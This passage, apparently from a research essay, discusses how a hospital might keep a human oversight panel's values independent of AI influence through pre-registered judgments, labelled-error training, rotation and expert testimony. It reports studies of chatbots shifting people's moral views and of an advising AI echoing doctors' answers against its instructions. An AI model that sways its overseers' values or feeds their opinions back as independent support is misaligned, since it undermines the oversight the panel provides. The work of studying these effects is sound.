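Members could instead use a coding agent to write and test software, but never ask it what the hospital ought to do. This would give them practical experience that a briefing can't. It would also prevent the kind of persuasion Lyu and colleagues tested, in which chatbots argued about right and wrong. When Teng and colleagues had a chatbot keep the conversation away from morality, people's ratings barely changed.

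The difficulty is that technical questions often contain moral ones. For example, choosing which staff can open a patient's record by default is an ordinary programming decision, but it also determines how much privacy patients have. An agent may make that choice without being asked when it fills in a default. A member who accepts hundreds of these defaults could come to see them as normal without discussing privacy with the agent.

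Members might also let the agent do the work they were supposed to learn from. The hospital could have it give hints, as the guided maths tutor did. Rousse and Scapini suggest an apprenticeship in which beginners work with AI under human mentors, so that they still develop judgment. They call their answer exploratory and worry that AI is eroding the junior jobs in which people used to learn.

To check whether members follow the rule, somebody would have to read a sample of their conversations. Questions like "is this safe enough to release?" would be a warning sign. The hospital should also record these members' answers separately, because regular use of an agent makes them exposed judges.

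### Learning from marked examples

Members can also train without using an assistant, by studying AI outputs that experts have marked as right or wrong. Researchers have tested this kind of training, mostly for recognising AI-made text and faces.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Participants randomly assigned to get feedback learned after each pair whether they had correctly told the two apart, but got no advice on what to look for. They averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for those without feedback and 50% expected from guessing. People without feedback did worst when they felt most certain, a problem that largely disappeared in the feedback group.

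How often participants used AI made no detectable difference in either group. This is encouraging for a panel, because a short session with marked examples helped people whether or not they used AI regularly. The frequent chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' study were far more accurate, but most of them had been selected for their accuracy.

Even training that helps people can leave them too suspicious of genuine work. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, spent about five minutes showing people typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth. Ordinary viewers without training spotted 31% of the AI faces and did worse than chance at telling them from real ones. A separate group with training spotted 51%, but this only brought them up to chance, so they must still have called about half the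 real faces fake. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports that, among 184 people, trained participants did 2.79 percentage points better overall than untrained ones, but training seemed to make people worse at recognising real faces. A panel with this problem would reject more sound changes, and the hospital might think its values had become stricter.

Predicting when an AI will be wrong is closer to what a panel does. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would rely on a language model for each of 20 exam questions, taught them the model's strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen people improved. The share of correct predictions rose from 60% to 92% on elementary maths but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions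 that didn't fit. The study had no untaught group and used the same questions both times, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Earlier researchers had found that similar lessons did not help people answer more questions correctly when they used the model. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may recognise that the model is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. Recognising a likely error would be enough for a panel member who can ask an engineer to look again.

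To decide which errors are worth teaching, they use two measures:

Coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

Error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct outputs that fit the pattern

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. Sixty of the changes concern staff who cover two wards, and 20 of those are faulty. This pattern is worth teaching because it has a coverage of 20/50, or 40%, and an error ratio of 20 faulty changes to 40 sound ones, or 0.5. The rule "long changes are risky" might cover 45 of the 50 faults, but if 600 sound changes are also long, its error ratio is only 0.075. Members who learned that rule would distrust most of the agent's work.

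The patterns also depend on the model. On one set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5 for GPT-3.5-turbo, but only one for GPT-4o. The hospital would need new examples whenever its supplier changed the model.

Labelled examples should influence members less than a conversation would, but the experts' labels can still reflect their values. "This test never runs" is a safer label than "this access is excessive", because the second depends on the expert's view of how much access is acceptable. Members who see mostly failures may also conclude that most AI work fails.

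### Judging before seeing the advice

Forensic scientists have a similar problem when they need information that may also bias them. A fingerprint examiner has to compare a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's prints, but an examiner who has already seen those prints may find matching features in a smudge that would otherwise have meant nothing. *Biased and Biasing* discusses the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Investigators criticised the circular reasoning behind the mistake, and their criticism was partly why the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in a fixed order.

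Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, and several co-authors propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. One version works like this:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene mark alone and records its features.
2. The examiner states how confident they are in each judgment.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's prints.
4. The examiner may revise a low-confidence judgment, but has to document the change.
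5. To revise a high-confidence judgment, the examiner needs a blind review by a colleague. A stricter laboratory could forbid such changes altogether.

Laboratories could instead cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete them. An earlier procedure allowed any change as long as the examiner documented it. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes possible bias easier to see but doesn't remove it. They suggest that when an examiner has low confidence in many features, several examiners should study the mark independently and then agree on a reading before anyone sees the suspect's prints.

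A later version covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. CSAFE (2022), an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes a practical tool for applying this version and notes that laboratories previously had little concrete guidance.

The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for this solution. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought a candidate looked more like the criminal if they were told the software had given a high similarity score, although the scores were random. 74% picked out one of the candidates, all of whom were presumably innocent. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which one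 mistaken identification involved substantial changes after the examiner had seen the reference prints. But they did not test the limits they proposed on such changes.

Advice from AI can also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

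Experiments that changed when people saw the AI's contribution have had mixed results. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products on a five-point scale. An AI summary of customer reviews moved their opinions in its direction by an estimated 0.9 points when they saw it before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when they saw it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it had the larger effect in about 27%. Asking panel members what influenced them is therefore a poor check on the AI's influence.

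Working alone before using AI seems to help less when people are rushed. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays with access to a language model at different stages. Late access preserved their performance best when they had enough time, but gave little benefit when they were rushed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates first, but still moved them towards the AI's, whether it was better or worse. They gave their own estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's, and time pressure increased the AI's influence.

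Seeing the advice late can also make decisions worse. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked on difficult diagnoses. Doctors who used AI from the start scored 85%, and those who answered alone before consulting it scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Doctors without AI scored 75%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the group that answered alone first.

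The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. It was told to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. But in a sample of cases where it had received that answer, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it had not. The hospital should therefore hide the panel's verdicts from any AI that advises it. Otherwise, members may mistake a repetition of their own opinion for independent support.

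Recording a verdict on a moral question does not stop people from changing their minds. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people about two dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. After each person answered, ChatGPT argued for the opposite view. About 32% reversed their verdict in one dilemma and 37% in the other. People who had been less confident were more likely to reverse, but trust in AI and previous use of language models did not predict reversals. Everyone saw a counterargument, so it is unclear whether some people changed their minds just from thinking again.

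A judgment made after seeing AI output may be compromised, so a values baseline should use the one recorded beforehand. That first judgment still has to be informed, so people should be briefed before they make it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding AI output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the main evidence and a confidence level. But it leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on AI or makes people stick to a wrong first answer.

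The hospital could test the later verdicts by including some deliberately bad advice, after warning members that it would. If members move towards bad advice as readily as good, they are following the AI rather than its reasons.

### Rest and rotation

Members could also take turns using AI, with weeks off between turns. They would keep much of what they had learned, while any temporary shift in values had time to fade. Rest would also help with the fatigue that Loth and colleagues reported.

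How well this works depends on how much of a shift is left after each break. Suppose every two weeks of use adds a shift of s, and a fraction r of the total remains after two weeks of rest. Over many rounds, the shift at the end of each period of use approaches

s / (1 − r)

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, 59% to 74% of the difference between the groups remained after two weeks. At those rates, the shift from repeated use would level off at about 2.4 to 3.8 times the effect of a single period of use. The chatbots in the experiment argued a moral position, and ordinary work may have weaker or shorter effects. But the results show that breaks from use can limit the shift without removing it.

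The hospital should measure the weights members assign at the end of each break. If these are a little further from their original answers at the start of every round, the breaks are too short. Replacing members permanently would avoid this gradual shift, but would use up people who have never worked with AI, who are already hard to find.

### Experts as witnesses

In the last design, the panel stays away from AI and questions people who use it, much as a jury hears witnesses. Unlike people who only read a briefing, panel members can ask about things nobody thought to tell them. If an engineer says a change is routine, the panel can ask who read it, what would happen if it failed, and when a similar change last went wrong.

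The engineers may pass on AI influence without mentioning AI. They might leave out harms they have stopped noticing, describe unread code as normal, or repeat an assistant's argument as their own. They may also have used an assistant to prepare for the panel's questions. Panel members are likely to trust them as experts, which makes any slant harder to resist.

Forensic science has the same problem when a biased examiner testifies. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, a review of bias among jurors, recommends dealing with the examiner's bias early, before it spreads and grows through the rest of the case. It suggests linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners record their findings before they see information that could bias them. The hospital's engineers could likewise write down their findings before they consult an assistant or each other. The panel should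 also hear from someone who disagrees with the engineers, preferably a security expert who still works by hand.

The hospital could check for influence by having each half of the panel question different engineers. If the halves then differ on cases where every consequence is stated, the engineers have probably affected the panelists' values. With fifteen people in each half, only a large difference would be noticeable.

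### A triage policy drafted by AI

Suppose the hospital asks an AI to draft a new triage policy, the rules for who gets seen first in the emergency department. The draft ranks patients by a score based on their vital signs and past records. Anyone without records gets an average score. People with minor injuries will wait longer, so that doctors can reach those likely to get worse.

The hospital combines three of the designs. First, a nurse and a doctor write a briefing without using AI. It covers how waiting affects different patients and how AI-written policies tend to go wrong. It might warn that a draft can cite a study that doesn't exist, or contain a rule that suits most patients but fails a rare group. Before the thirty panel members learn what the AI-written draft proposes, they each look at twenty pairs of patients, decide who in each pair should go first, and record how confident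 they are.

They then learn how the draft would rank each pair, and they answer again. They see its rules in plain words written by the nurse and doctor, without the AI's arguments for those rules. Finally, they question an emergency doctor who uses AI every day, an engineer who has tested the score, and a nurse who opposes the draft, and then answer a third time.

One pair is a confused 84-year-old with a mild fever and no records, and a 35-year-old with a painful broken wrist and a history of heart trouble. The draft ranks the younger patient first. Suppose 26 of the 30 members initially choose the older patient, 23 still do after seeing the draft, and only 14 do after questioning the witnesses. The three sets of answers show that most of the change came with the testimony, so the hospital knows to examine the testimony, although collecting the answers doesn't prevent influence.

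The doctor may have explained that the heart condition makes a sudden collapse much more likely than the members had assumed, which would be a good reason to change an answer. Or the doctor may only have remarked that staff elsewhere had stopped arguing with the score. To find out which, the hospital could give the new fact to a few people who hadn't heard the testimony. If they change their answers too, the fact alone was probably enough to change the members' answers. This would work like the blind review in linear sequential unmasking, and it would matter most when members had been very confident at first. The hospital should also repeat a few pairs without any new information, to see how often people change their answers.

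The three designs together let the panel answer some questions about the draft but not others:

| Question | What the panel can do |
|---|---|
| Should the confused patient go before the one with the broken wrist? | Answer after the first briefing, and explain why |
| Is it fair to give people without records an average score? | Answer once witnesses have explained who lacks records and how the score affects them |
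| How much longer may people with minor injuries wait? | Answer once it has estimates of the extra wait and the harm it would prevent |
| Does the score identify the patients who will get worse? | Ask for a test on past cases, then say how many missed patients would be too many |
| Will nurses still overrule the score after a year of using it? | Ask for a trial period, because neither the briefing nor the witnesses can settle this |

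The panel could even point out something about missing records that the witnesses had overlooked. The engineer may think it is neutral to give people without records an average score, but a panel member who has worked with homeless people may know that many of them have no records and are much sicker than average.

### Partial protection

The main objection is that nobody has shown that any of these designs preserves both informed judgment and values over months. Most of the training studies lasted a single session, and the experiments on values lasted a few weeks at most. Restricting members to neutral tasks may not be enough, since people's priorities shifted temporarily in Rahman and colleagues' experiment even though the chatbots were neutral.

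But a comparison group can be useful even if some influence reaches it, as long as its values change less than the overseers' do. In the earlier example of secondhand influence, two fifths of the engineers' shift reached the panel, which left a gap of 0.3 between the two groups' harm weights. With thirty people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.3 in individual weights, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.15, so the hospital would notice that something had changed.

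However, it could not safely let the same panel decide. The panel's own weight would have fallen to 0.8, low enough for the panel to approve the software change it was supposed to reject. A partly protected panel can therefore raise an alarm but still give the wrong verdict.

The test could miss smaller shifts. If the engineers' weight fell only to 0.8, their verdict would still reverse. If the same share of that shift reached the panel, the panel's weight would be 0.92, and the gap of 0.12 would be too small to distinguish from chance. Tracking how much each person changes, instead of comparing the two groups once, would make the test more sensitive. It would also detect a shift that affected both groups equally.

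The hospital could also give ten of its thirty members only written briefings and compare them with the twenty who have more contact with AI. With groups that small, the difference in weight would have to exceed about 0.23 before the hospital could be reasonably sure it wasn't due to chance.
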